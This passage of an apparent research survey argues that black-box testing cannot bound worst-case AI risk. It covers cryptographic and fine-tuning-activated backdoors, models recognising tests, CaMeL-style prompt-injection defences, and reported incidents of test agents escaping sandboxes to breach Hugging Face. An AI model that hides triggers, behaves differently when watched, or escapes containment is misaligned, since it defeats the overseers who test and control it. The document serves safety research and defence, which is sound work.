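The adaptive bound is small because Srivastava fixes the deployment distribution before drawing the triggers. A fraudster who knew the triggers would send them on purpose, which would raise δ without making the triggers easier for a tester to find.

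### A trigger that only an attacker can produce

Srivastava models this attacker with a trapdoor one-way function. Anyone who has the function can compute it, but reversing it is practically impossible without a secret key called the trapdoor. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but cryptographers widely assume they do.

Suppose every request to the refund agent contains an order reference and a code. The agent applies the function to the code and does harm if the result equals the order reference. A fraudster who holds the trapdoor can work backwards from any order reference to a matching code, so every request the fraudster sends can be a trigger. In Srivastava's extreme case, all deployment requests are such triggers, and δ = 1.

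If the reference and the code are each 128 bits long, a tester who sends a random pair has a 1 in 2^128 chance of a match, or about 3 in 10^39. Even a billion billion such tests would almost certainly find no match.

The construction fails if the tester can compute the function forwards. The tester could then pick any code, apply the function to it, and use the result as the order reference, which gives a working trigger without reversing the function. Srivastava states that the proof requires the tester to lack this access. But the agent has to compute the function, so someone who reads the weights might be able to extract it. The result therefore applies only to black-box testing, and Srivastava has a separate theorem for probes that read a model's internals.

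A long random password stored in the weights would also defeat black-box testers, who could only guess it, so cryptography isn't needed for that. But a cryptographic trapdoor lets the fraudster make a different code for every order, so blocking one code doesn't stop the next.

### Backdoors that resist inspection

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) had already given a stronger construction. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank checks the model's accuracy on its own data and finds nothing wrong. The firm then secretly sells applicants instructions for changing a few digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves the loan.

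The backdoor uses a digital signature. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one. The firm builds only the public key into the model. The model checks whether part of each application is a valid signature on the rest, and changes its decision if it is.

Someone who reads the weights can find the public key but can't make a valid signature, so the backdoor survives the forward computation that breaks Srivastava's trapdoor. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, with or without the weights. Seeing applications that used the backdoor doesn't help anyone make new ones.

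More training may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any neural network, at a similar size and with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function but gradient descent, the usual training method, does not change it.

Someone who reads the weights can't trigger the backdoor, but they may notice that the model contains a signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) calls a backdoor black-box undetectable if no efficient tester can recognise it from queries alone, and white-box undetectable if no efficient tester can recognise it even with every weight and all the training data.

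Goldwasser and colleagues achieved white-box undetectability, but only for very simple networks, such as random Fourier feature networks, which have one hidden layer. The trainer draws that layer's weights at random from a bell curve, passes the layer's results through a cosine function, and trains only the output layer. A malicious trainer instead draws the weights from a distribution that looks like a bell curve but has a repeating pattern in one secret direction. Adding a secret vector to any input then flips the sign of every feature, which reverses the model's decision. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers consider intractable.

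The malicious trainer can run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers, so a client who checked everything else would find nothing wrong. But anyone who compares one altered input with its original can recover the vector and use it on other inputs, so this version lacks the protection against copying that signatures provide.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) adds that the white-box construction works only for single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, and that Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try it on any real architecture. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) makes a more damaging criticism of the Fourier version, which is that someone without the secret can efficiently find altered inputs that work at least as well, so the backdoor gives its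 owner no real advantage.

Their own construction covers deep networks. The creator can add a secret vector to any input to make a very different input that gives nearly the same output. In a system that recognises people or products, this could produce a false match. The backdoored weights are statistically so close to honest ones that even unlimited computing power would barely help distinguish them. Honest networks of this kind also contain such pairs of inputs, but nobody can find them efficiently without the secret.

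The theorem requires a first layer of random weights that training never changes. The later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range. Developers normally train the first layer of a language model, so the result doesn't apply to the refund agent. Bogdanov and colleagues also describe earlier work that covered language models by using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that any two that do the same thing look alike. This technique is far too inefficient to use, and even the honest models would have to contain scrambled circuits.

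*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes backdoors in modern networks that escape selected detection methods, but it does not prove that every method must fail. It also describes language models with cryptographic functions built into the weights. No efficient attacker can trigger those backdoors without the secret, even after reading the weights, but an inspector may still detect that something is there. The case against relying on queries is therefore much stronger than the case against inspecting a practical language model.

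A developer can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose averaging the model's answers over many slightly altered copies of each input, so that a small change to the input can't reverse the decision. This works if the attacker's changes are much smaller than the developer's alterations. An attacker who knows the size of the alterations can make bigger changes, and larger alterations make the model less accurate.

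### Models that fail after an update

Everything so far concerns a model that stays the same after testing. But developers often keep training their models, and the operator might update the refund agent every month with recent customer conversations. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., ICML 2026) proves that querying a model can't establish how it will behave after even one such update.

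A model with two weights illustrates the argument. It multiplies its input by one weight and then by the other. The output equals the input whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1, so no query could tell these two models apart. But training changes each weight in proportion to the other. Suppose a training example lowers each weight in the first model by 0.001, which reduces their product from 1 to 0.998. The same example would lower the 10 by 0.0001 and the 0.1 by 0.01, reducing the second model's product from 1 to 0.90, a change about fifty times as large.

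In a larger network, where the weights form matrices, Bakman and colleagues multiply one layer by a matrix A and the next by its inverse. The two cancel out, so every output stays the same, but the network now responds differently to training. If the layer is wide enough, they can choose A so that one training update makes the model give a particular forbidden answer. The number of forbidden answers they can hide this way grows in proportion to the layer's width.

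Even unlimited queries before the update would not reveal the risk. The update data can be harmless and unrelated to the forbidden answers. But the proof covers a simplified network in which training changes only the last two layers, and whoever chooses A must know the update data and the size of the update in advance. The proof shows that for almost any update there is a model that would fail, but not that a single model would fail after every update.

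The experiments used two real language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, and a different method. The researchers trained a "fragile" version of each to answer safely before any update, but unsafely after one update on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. They then updated the fragile versions on other harmless data: different Alpaca examples, a similar collection called Dolly, and school mathematics problems from a set called GSM8K. The table gives the share of safe answers to AdvBench's harmful prompts.

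| Update | Original Llama | Fragile Llama | Original Mistral | Fragile Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 95.4% | 85.2% | 94.8% |
| Alpaca, same examples | 97.3% | 8.5% | 80.9% | 4.4% |
| Alpaca, other examples | 97.3% | 9.4% | 85.1% | 23.2% |
| Dolly | 98.7% | 22.3% | 78.8% | 8.0% |
| GSM8K | 97.5% | 92.3% | 78.6% | 85.3% |

A buyer who chose between the two Mistral models on their scores before the update would have picked the fragile one. One update with Alpaca or Dolly data made it fail on most of the prompts. Updating it on mathematics problems had much less effect, so not every kind of update brought out the hidden behaviour.

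In a privacy test, the fragile models also went from revealing none of the information they were supposed to have forgotten to scoring the maximum for leakage after the Alpaca update. The fragile Llama's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 55% to 6%, because the researchers had trained it to answer dishonestly after an update. With an update a tenth as large, however, they could not produce a model that was safe before the update and unsafe after it.

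Bakman and colleagues built these models to fail, and they leave open whether ordinary training ever produces such fragility.

A fairly simple precaution for the operator is to test the agent again after every update. The fragile models misbehaved openly once they changed, and ordinary tests detected this. Retesting doesn't help with a trigger that the new tests also miss, or with a model that keeps learning while in use.

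### Triggers without an attacker

A trigger can also arise without an attacker, as in a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use *evaluation awareness*.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell evaluations from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model questions about where a transcript came from. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Among each company's closed models, the newest scored highest.

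Li and colleagues found that questions chosen to work well for one model could do little better than chance on another, so they selected questions separately for each model. They also found that the models judged conversations partly by the style of the AI system that had written the replies. Replacing the most recent messages with new ones didn't remove this effect, so it may be a weakness of tests that replay old conversations.

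These scores measure what a model can do when asked directly. They don't show that the model makes the same judgement during its work, or that its behaviour depends on that judgement. Anthropic has looked for both by examining internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of the company's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, internal activity suggested the model was treating the conversation as a possible test.

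Someone reading only the model's answers would have missed most of this awareness. It appeared only in the internal activity in 6.5% of individual turns, and in both the activity and the text in 0.3%. About 96% of the turns with clear internal signs therefore had no sign in the text.

Anthropic suppressed internal activity related to awareness of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6 to find out whether that awareness affects behaviour. The system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. Anthropic concludes that the model may be more likely to assist misuse in real conditions than its tests suggested. But it also suggests that checking for a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, and that the model might do the same with real users. Mowshowitz thinks it shouldn't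 be very hard to find out which explanation is right.

In the system card for the later Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports "concerning hints" that the model recognises tests, and says the model tends to consider what score its answers will get. Anthropic found only modest effects on behaviour but plans to monitor both trends.

This is good evidence that a trigger can arise without an attacker, but current models are some way from Srivastava's worst case. In Williams and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 mistook up to 1.1% of traditional evaluations for real use. If the refund agent made mistakes at that rate, and did serious harm whenever it classified a request as real, 10,000 tests would expose it about 110 times. The bound matters only if the expected number of such mistakes across all the tests is less than about one.

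A model could get closer to that by misbehaving only when the signs of real use were very strong. It would then miss many chances to do harm, which would lower δ, but ε might be close to zero. An AUROC score doesn't measure how often a model can be that certain. Mistaken classifications also don't help the tester if they occur only in tests where the agent has no opportunity to do harm.

### What worst-case models say about ordinary ones

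Srivastava and Bakman et al. both concede that worst-case models are a poor guide to the model a developer is likely to have, but they argue that their results still matter in practice.

Srivastava replies that the underlying problem is ordinary, because it arises whenever some users work in conditions that the tests barely covered. The example of the self-driving car in the snow doesn't depend on cryptography. But testers can look for snow, and such examples provide little evidence about how often a condition that nobody has thought of leads to serious harm.

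Bakman and colleagues suggest that milder versions of their result may occur naturally, for instance after several harmless updates. They cite an earlier study in which overfitting a model to as few as ten harmless examples broke its safety training. They also argue that a developer can make a fragile model pass any fixed benchmark by adding that benchmark to the training data. This is their response to the objection that more thorough testing might have exposed their fragile models, which, unlike the ones in the proof, were not exact copies of safe ones. A dishonest developer could train on a benchmark for this purpose, but something similar might also happen by accident if an honest developer trains on public safety questions until the model answers them well.

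*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) provides the strongest support for the objection. Many attacks work by poisoning, in which the attacker slips examples with false labels into the training data. The backdoor works only if the model learns from those examples, through ordinary training, the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can then repeat the training and learn the rule too. Poisoned labels therefore can't install a trigger that is easy for the attacker to use but impossible for a defender to reconstruct.

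Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and the defender's success rose together when the secret rule was easy to learn, but neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard to learn. This result does not apply to the undetectable backdoors, because their creators write them into the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers used in training. An operator that trained its own agent and controlled the process therefore has much less reason to worry about them than one that bought a model from a stranger.

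But this doesn't solve the problem for black-box testing, because Kaneko's defender needs the model's weights and many labelled triggers. Kaneko notes that access to the weights doesn't by itself provide those triggers. A model can easily learn a simple secret phrase, and a defender can easily reconstruct it from enough examples, but until those examples turn up, a tester still has to guess the phrase.

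The proofs don't address how common hidden triggers are, which is an empirical question. Suppose the operator believes that only 1 agent in 1,000 has a trigger like the one in the fraud example, which appears in 1 in 100,000 test requests and 1 in 1,000 real ones and always causes serious harm. After 10,000 clean tests, the probability that the agent has such a trigger falls only to about 1 in 1,100. Most operators in this position would have a safe agent, but those who didn't would face 1,000 serious harmful actions a day. Averaged across all these operators, that is about 330 serious harmful actions per operator per year, while the target is one. To meet the target even on average, the operator would need grounds, before any testing, to believe that fewer than 1 agent in 330,000 has such a trigger.

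## What the proofs make necessary, and how to choose a safeguard

Srivastava concludes that when black-box tests leave the risk undetermined, architectural constraints, training-time guarantees, inspection of internals and deployment monitoring become "mathematically necessary" for worst-case safety. The theorems show only that test answers alone can't provide a worst-case bound if the tester has probably never encountered the trigger. A developer who wants such a bound therefore needs more information, or a restriction on what the model can do. To prove that inspection is necessary, for example, Srivastava would have to show that no bound exists without it, whatever else the developer does. The paper doesn't prove this for any of the four measures.

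### Doing without each measure

The refund agent's operator could do without inspection if it paid refunds from a prepaid account that held 5,000 dollars and that only staff could refill. This assumes that the agent can do no other harm and that the company can afford to lose the money. Even the worst possible agent would then cost the company at most 5,000 dollars per refill, whether or not it had a trigger that inspection might have revealed.

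A small shop could do without an architectural constraint. Suppose its bank takes three days to settle each refund, and staff check every refund within two days. Staff can cancel a bad payment before the money leaves, so monitoring is enough as long as they recognise fraud.

A company that only wants to sort a fixed archive of 50,000 old complaints doesn't need to monitor the model after release. It can run the model once on the whole archive, have staff check the answers, and use the ones they approve. No new requests will arrive, so the test and deployment distributions are the same, and the company doesn't need any of the four measures.

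A limit on attempts can take the place of a training-time guarantee. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers dangerous tasks that an agent can complete only by passing a series of milestones, such as setting up its own computing infrastructure. Testers start the agent several times at each milestone, and it fails every time. How reassuring this is depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure in use. Suppose there are k milestones and each attempt at one has a small probability p of success. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, its chance of finishing within B attempts is about B × p^k. If it keeps its progress, the chance is about (Bp)^k / k!, which grows much faster with B.

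With four milestones and ten failed runs at each, testers can claim with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts, provided that each failure erases its progress. If the agent keeps its progress, they can claim this for only 10 attempts. A developer can therefore get the 1% bound by resetting the agent after each failure and stopping it after 169 attempts, without knowing how the model was trained.

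This bound still needs the linking assumption that, at every milestone, the agent is no more likely to succeed in use than in the tests. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that the tests don't check this assumption and show how it could fail. Suppose a hidden condition holds throughout one campaign in a thousand and makes every attempt in that campaign succeed. A task with two milestones then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of completion, whereas multiplying the success rates at the separate milestones would give 1 in a million.

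Sometimes testing on a better sample is enough. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) studies models that predict experimental results so that designers can pick promising candidates without running every experiment. In an audit on ordinary data, two models failed at almost the same rate (24.7% and 25.2%), but in actual use one never failed and the other always did. An audit of the whole selection process would have needed only about 300 rounds to certify a failure rate below 1%.

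### Whether the four measures are enough

Srivastava proves a theorem about only one of the measures, inspection with a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity). The theorem also assumes the tester has samples from the deployment distribution, which the black-box tester didn't have, and those samples could account for all of the improvement. A tester who had them could run the model on them and average the losses. To estimate the refund agent's risk to within 1 in 365 million at 95% confidence, Srivastava's formula requires about 13 billion billion real requests, even with a perfect probe. Averaging would require about a fiftieth as many, by the same statistical inequality.

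Srivastava leaves open whether training or architecture can provably prevent hidden triggers. An architectural constraint that doesn't prevent them can still limit the harm they do, as the prepaid account does.

Even all four measures together may leave too much risk, because one fault can disable several of them. *SAGE* (2026) proves that if a common cause can make every layer fail at once, then without further assumptions nobody can certify that the system's failure probability is lower than the probability of that cause. If a software fault switched off all four measures on one request in a million, the operator could not certify a risk below one in a million, which is 365 times its target.

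*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that a different set of safeguards is necessary: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks one against the other. The paper points out that a linking assumption can stop being true after release. For example, a self-driving car might complete a million test miles safely, but other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once those drivers get used to them. This is a good objection to relying on tests, but a proof based on a world model has a similar weakness, because it holds only if the model includes every relevant effect. For the refund agent, the model would have to describe everything a fraudster might try.

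Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that an agent needs three separate layers of checks. In their example, a robot in a care setting must follow its instructions, enter only the rooms currently open to it, and move safely. They argue that no single check can cover all three requirements because the facts needed become available at different times. But the number three comes from their definition of safety. An agent that only issues refunds has no movements to control, so the third layer would have very little to check.

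### Which part of the bound each measure changes

Srivastava's bound on the expected error of random testing is (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m. The table below is this report's own derivation from that formula, not one of Srivastava's results.

| Measure | What it changes | How |
|---|---|---|
| Architectural constraint | L or δ | A cap on what the agent can do lowers L. A filter that keeps the mix of requests in use close to the mix in testing brings δ down towards ε. |
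| Training-time guarantee | The set of possible models | A proof that training cannot produce the unsafe model removes it from consideration, so the tester has nothing to tell apart. |
| Inspection of internals | (1 − ε)^m | A scan of the model adds an observation that can separate the two models even if no test contained the trigger. It multiplies this factor by (2 − sensitivity − specificity). |
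| Deployment monitoring | (1 − ε)^m and the number of requests exposed | Real requests contain the trigger with probability δ, so watching n of them multiplies this factor by (1 − δ)^n. Stopping the agent limits the total harm. |

Lowering this bound removes an obstacle to estimating the risk, but it doesn't prove that the risk is low. For example, if a filter made δ equal to ε, the bound after 10,000 tests would be at most about nine serious harmful actions a day, but the operator's upper limit from the rule of three would still be 300 a day.

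How much inspection lowers the bound depends heavily on its accuracy. If a scan flags 90% of unsafe models and clears 95% of safe ones, the last factor is 0.15, and the earlier bound falls from about 45,000 serious harmful actions a day to about 6,800. Both percentages have to apply to the trigger in question, and they are hard to measure for a trigger nobody has seen.

Monitoring finds common triggers quickly. If fraudsters include a trigger in one of every 1,000 requests, it will appear after about a minute and a half on average. But unless the monitors can stop the resulting action before it takes effect, the first one they detect uses up the operator's allowance for the year.

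### Smaller, narrower or no release

The operator could also begin with a small release. At 1,000 requests a day, the same fraud trigger would cause one serious harmful action a day instead of 1,000. A pilot of this size would limit the damage but provide too little evidence for a full release. After a year without a serious harmful action, the upper limit on such actions at full traffic would still be about eight a day. Fraudsters might also ignore the agent until it handled enough money to be worth their time.

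Developers can also limit who has access. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates the expected harm from misuse by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success. It then multiplies the harm that AI adds by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a public online service and lower for a service open only to vetted users. The factor can exceed 1 for published weights.

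Anterola and colleagues consider a model that can carry out a complete cyberattack on a simulated company network. To keep the expected harm below a billion dollars a year, exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of its level under public access. They chose many of the inputs for illustration, and they don't claim that any existing vetting scheme achieves such a reduction. Their more robust point is that the same model may be too dangerous for public release but acceptable under strict access controls.

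Who gets access first can matter too. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a release in which defenders receive a new model before attackers do, which gives them time to repair their systems. For models whose weights will eventually be public, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends widening access gradually, so that the developer can adjust its safeguards before the weights are released.

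Narrowing the use can be more effective than either. An operator that can't see inside a model may still know its users, its own rules and the risks of its business, and *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* proposes using this knowledge to test the application. The refund operator could go further and replace free text with a form that offers 12 reasons for a refund, 50 product types and 10 price bands, which allows only 6,000 combinations. If the agent sees nothing else and always gives the same answer to the same input, the operator can test every combination, with fewer tests than it has already run. Without free text, a fraudster couldn't enter a secret code. However, customers with unusual problems would have to wait for a member of staff.

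A system with a certificate of the kind *Bounding the Black Box* proposes needs a detector to flag inputs outside the declared range while it runs. A form keeps such inputs out from the start.

If none of these options reduces the risk enough, the operator can choose not to release the agent. Under Kaur's rule, a developer should release a model only if the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1 to N, where an unsafe release would be N times as bad as an unnecessary delay. In the earlier example, the odds that the agent had a fraud trigger were about 1 to 1,100 after testing, so the operator should wait if N is more than 1,100. This conclusion applies on average and depends on the operator's initial guess that 1 agent in 1,000 has such a trigger.

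Withholding a model from release doesn't remove all risk. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) points out that a system can harm outside organisations while its developer is still testing it, and that testers sometimes relax safeguards on purpose to see what the model will do. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes one such case, in which OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

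### A decision procedure

An operator can choose among these options by answering four questions in order.

1. Can it repair the harm? If it can, and can afford to, ordinary tests are enough for a release. If it can't, it should first look for a cap or a narrower use that makes the worst outcome tolerable. If it finds one that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, it can release the system within that limit and treat the other measures as extra protection. Otherwise it needs evidence about the model itself, and should keep any release small until it has that evidence.

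2. Can it, or an auditor, read the weights? Without them, the operator has to rely mainly on constraints and monitoring. More queries can make up for limited access in some audits but not in others. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to carry out audits with different amounts of access, data and computing power. To measure how differently a model treated two groups, data and computing power mattered more than access. To detect that a developer had reported the model's answer to a different input, access to the model's internal layers was decisive. None of their audits looked for hidden triggers, so the results are only a rough guide here.

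3. Does it trust the developer? If it trained the model itself and controlled the process, its training records are useful evidence. A dishonest developer could falsify such records, or plant a backdoor that inspection would miss. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of outside assurance. The lowest is an audit lasting a few weeks that relies mostly on querying the models. Only the highest involves continuous checks designed to detect active deception. Actual investigations can be much more limited. After the Hugging Face breach, according to Goyal and colleagues, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and could not query the main model involved. An operator that distrusts the developer should therefore prefer limits that it enforces outside the model.

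4. Will the model change? A training-time guarantee or a scan may not apply to the next version, whereas a limit in the payment service stays in force. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats each changed version as a new candidate. The operator freezes it, audits it, and tries it with limited traffic or permissions before adopting it fully. If the trial goes badly, the operator restores the old version. The candidate must not change itself during the trial, because the operator would then be watching a model that nobody had audited.

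The refund agent can do irreversible harm, and its operator may want to update it every month. The operator should therefore start with limits in the payment service, regardless of who trained the model or whether anyone can read its weights.

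## Architectural constraints on what a system can do

The operator of an AI agent that issues refunds can start by setting two limits in the payment service. The service rejects any refund above 50 dollars and any refund that would bring the day's total above 5,000 dollars. With only the first limit, the operator could lose 50 million dollars in a day if the agent paid 50 dollars on each of a million requests. The second limit caps the daily loss at 5,000 dollars.

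The service keeps a running total of refunds, which starts at zero each day. It pays a refund only if the total plus the refund is no more than 5,000 dollars, and then adds the refund to the total. This proves that the total can never exceed 5,000 dollars, whatever the agent requests. As with the prepaid account, this is true even if the agent has an undetectable backdoor.

The limit applies to money, not to the number of serious harmful actions. A thief could still take a hundred refunds of 50 dollars every day, or about 1.8 million dollars a year if nobody notices. If staff review the refunds every evening and can switch the agent off, the thief gets only one day's refunds, or 5,000 dollars.

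The limit delays refunds for some honest customers. If one request in a thousand deserves a refund of 40 dollars, the agent should pay out 40,000 dollars a day to 1,000 customers, but the service will stop after 125 refunds. The other 875 customers have to wait for a member of staff. A thief who used up the allowance every morning would make all 1,000 wait. A separate limit for each customer would help if thieves can't easily open new accounts.

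### What an external limit assumes

The proof holds only if the service works as described. If two 50-dollar refunds arrive together and the service reads the total as 4,950 dollars for both before adding either, it will pay both and end the day at 5,050. To prevent this, it has to check and update the total in a single step. A total that resets at midnight also lets a thief take 5,000 dollars just before midnight and another 5,000 just after.

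A more serious problem is that the agent may have another way to spend money, such as a tool that issues gift vouchers or an account that can raise the limit. A limit on refunds also doesn't stop the agent from sending one customer's address to another customer.

Developers can overestimate the barriers that limit what their agents can reach. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

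*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico et al., 2026) cites the Hugging Face breach as a reason for stronger controls on what agents share and which tools they use. Those controls are also software that someone has to check, but checking them is usually easier than checking the model. A payment service, for example, is small enough for engineers to read every line. The operator can also place a spending limit where the agent has no access to it, such as at the bank that holds the agent's prepaid account.

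### Permissions and input gates

A permission system controls which tools an agent may use and what it may do with them. *Progent*, one of the systems that *AgentGuardian* (2026) reviews, has a human-readable language for writing such rules. For example, an operator might allow refunds only to the card that paid for an order, and only up to the order's price. A thief could then gain at most the price of what they had bought.

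An input gate controls what reaches the model. The refund form with 6,000 possible combinations is a strong gate because ordinary software can reject any other input. A classifier that judges free text is another model that an attacker might fool. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) cites a result that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient prompt filter exists for certain large models.

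### A simple controller in reserve

A payment service can stop acting, but a car on a motorway needs continuous control. The Simplex architecture provides this with two controllers. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify does the driving, while a simple, verified one stands by. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the car reaches a state from which that controller could no longer keep it safe. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a similar design for self-driving cars, with a backup system that follows fewer safety rules and makes weaker assumptions about its surroundings.

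Suppose the simple controller can only brake. A car travelling at 30 metres per second, whose brakes slow it by 6 metres per second every second, needs 75 metres to stop. If the monitor checks the road ten times a second, the car travels 3 metres between checks, so the monitor has to switch to the simple controller while at least 78 metres of road are clear. On snow, the brakes might slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second, and it would need 225 metres to stop. A monitor set for dry roads would then switch far too late, even though both it and the simple controller worked as designed.

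For the refund agent, the simple controller could be a rule that pays only when the warehouse has scanned a returned item and otherwise sends the request to staff. The monitor would have to switch to this controller before the payment was sent.

### Separating instructions from data

Agents that read emails, web pages and other material written by strangers are exposed to prompt injection. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps such material away from the part of the agent that decides what to do. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) describes how CaMeL works.

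A "privileged" model reads the user's request and writes a short program that lists the tool calls needed. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads material from strangers and picks out details such as an address. Ordinary software then runs the program. It tags each detail with its source and who may read it, and checks the tags against rules before every tool call. A hidden instruction might make the quarantined model pick out the wrong address, but it can't add a step to the program. The rules can limit the damage from wrong details, for instance by blocking payments to an account number that came from an email.

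CaMeL trusts the user, which is a problem for the refund agent because the user may be the thief. The operator would need to generate the program from company policy and show the customer's message only to the quarantined model. A thief could still falsely claim that a parcel arrived broken, and the program would then follow the branch that pays refunds. Researchers call this "branch steering", and CaMeL doesn't prevent it.

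#### The cost in usefulness

The privileged model has to write its program before any model has read the material, so it can't change its approach after seeing a document. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), co-written by a researcher who also worked on CaMeL, measured how much this matters on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench. In this benchmark, one agent delegates professional tasks to four others. When every agent used CaMeL, the share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points across the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

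CaMeL is also significantly slower than lightweight defences that filter or reword prompts, according to *ToolFence* (2026).

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the benefit on another benchmark, with 949 attacks on each model. The average success rate fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with it. GPT-4.1 gained the most, since 36.1% of attacks on it had succeeded without CaMeL. None had succeeded against GPT-5.5, so the test showed no benefit for that model. But by the rule of three, 949 failed attacks are consistent with a success rate as high as about 3 in 1,000. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that attackers who adapt have beaten every frontier model in a large red-teaming exercise, so the case for CaMeL rests more on its design than on its test score.

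Some systems tag data and use the tags to restrict what an agent can do. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) includes a rule that blocks tool calls once untrusted data has entered the agent's context. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes another that lets data leave only if every recipient has permission to read it. Anything computed from tagged data usually gets the same tag, so the tags spread and the rules block more and more harmless actions, a problem called label creep.

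Gregory and colleagues simulated label creep in over 9,000 abstract tasks, without running any language models. Tags spread less when agents communicated directly instead of through intermediaries, and when the work was divided among more agents. But the number of links to monitor grows quickly, from 10 for five fully connected agents to 190 for twenty. Even the ideal layout for each task didn't prevent label creep, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that operators also need safe ways to remove tags.

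The refund agent would need this, because every refund depends on a customer's message and a rule against acting on untrusted data would block them all. The operator could remove the tag from an order number once the payment service had confirmed that the order existed and belonged to that customer.

#### Several agents, and checks before the program runs

The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests all had the same cause. One agent correctly treated some text as untrusted, but then included it in its instructions to another agent, which trusted them. The researchers prove that this weakness exists in any hierarchy of two or more such agents if at least one tool returns untrusted data. The proof assumes that users can ask the agents to pass results to one another.

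Multi-CaMeL, a successor to CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack succeeded against it. On AssetOpsBench, its task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than ordinary CaMeL's on average, but only 0.85 points lower with the two strongest models.

CaMeLoT, another successor, checks the program before it runs. CaMeL's rules apply to one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a requirement about the whole program, such as that the agent must eventually close every ticket it opens. CaMeLoT turns the program into a map of every path it could take, and a standard tool called a model checker searches for a path that breaks a rule. A rule that every refund needs earlier approval would look like this:

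AG(refund → approved)

"A" means on every path and "G" means at every step. If the model checker finds a path that breaks the rule, CaMeLoT describes that path to the privileged model, which then tries to repair the program.

CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe programs in one test, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This is unsurprising because Nikolaou and colleagues had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express. They also ran both systems on 97 tasks that contained no attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL completed 49. Both systems blocked 17, and another 22 failed under both because the program didn't do what the user wanted. The researchers didn't run the tasks without a defence, so it isn't clear how many of the failures were due to CaMeL.

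### Proving that a system is safe

The proof about the payment service is a small example of what Dalrymple and colleagues call guaranteed safe AI. The world model is the description of how the service updates its total. The specification is that refunds never exceed 5,000 dollars a day. The verifier is the person or program that checks the proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. World models range from none at all, through trained simulators that nobody can inspect, to models that experts have audited or derived from the laws of physics. The top option is a specification that holds in every possible world, and so needs no world model. Verifiers range from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. Automated black-box red-teaming is only level 4. Strong guarantees start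 at level 8, where the verifier can at least calculate how much of the range of possibilities it has not covered.

#### When the world model is wrong

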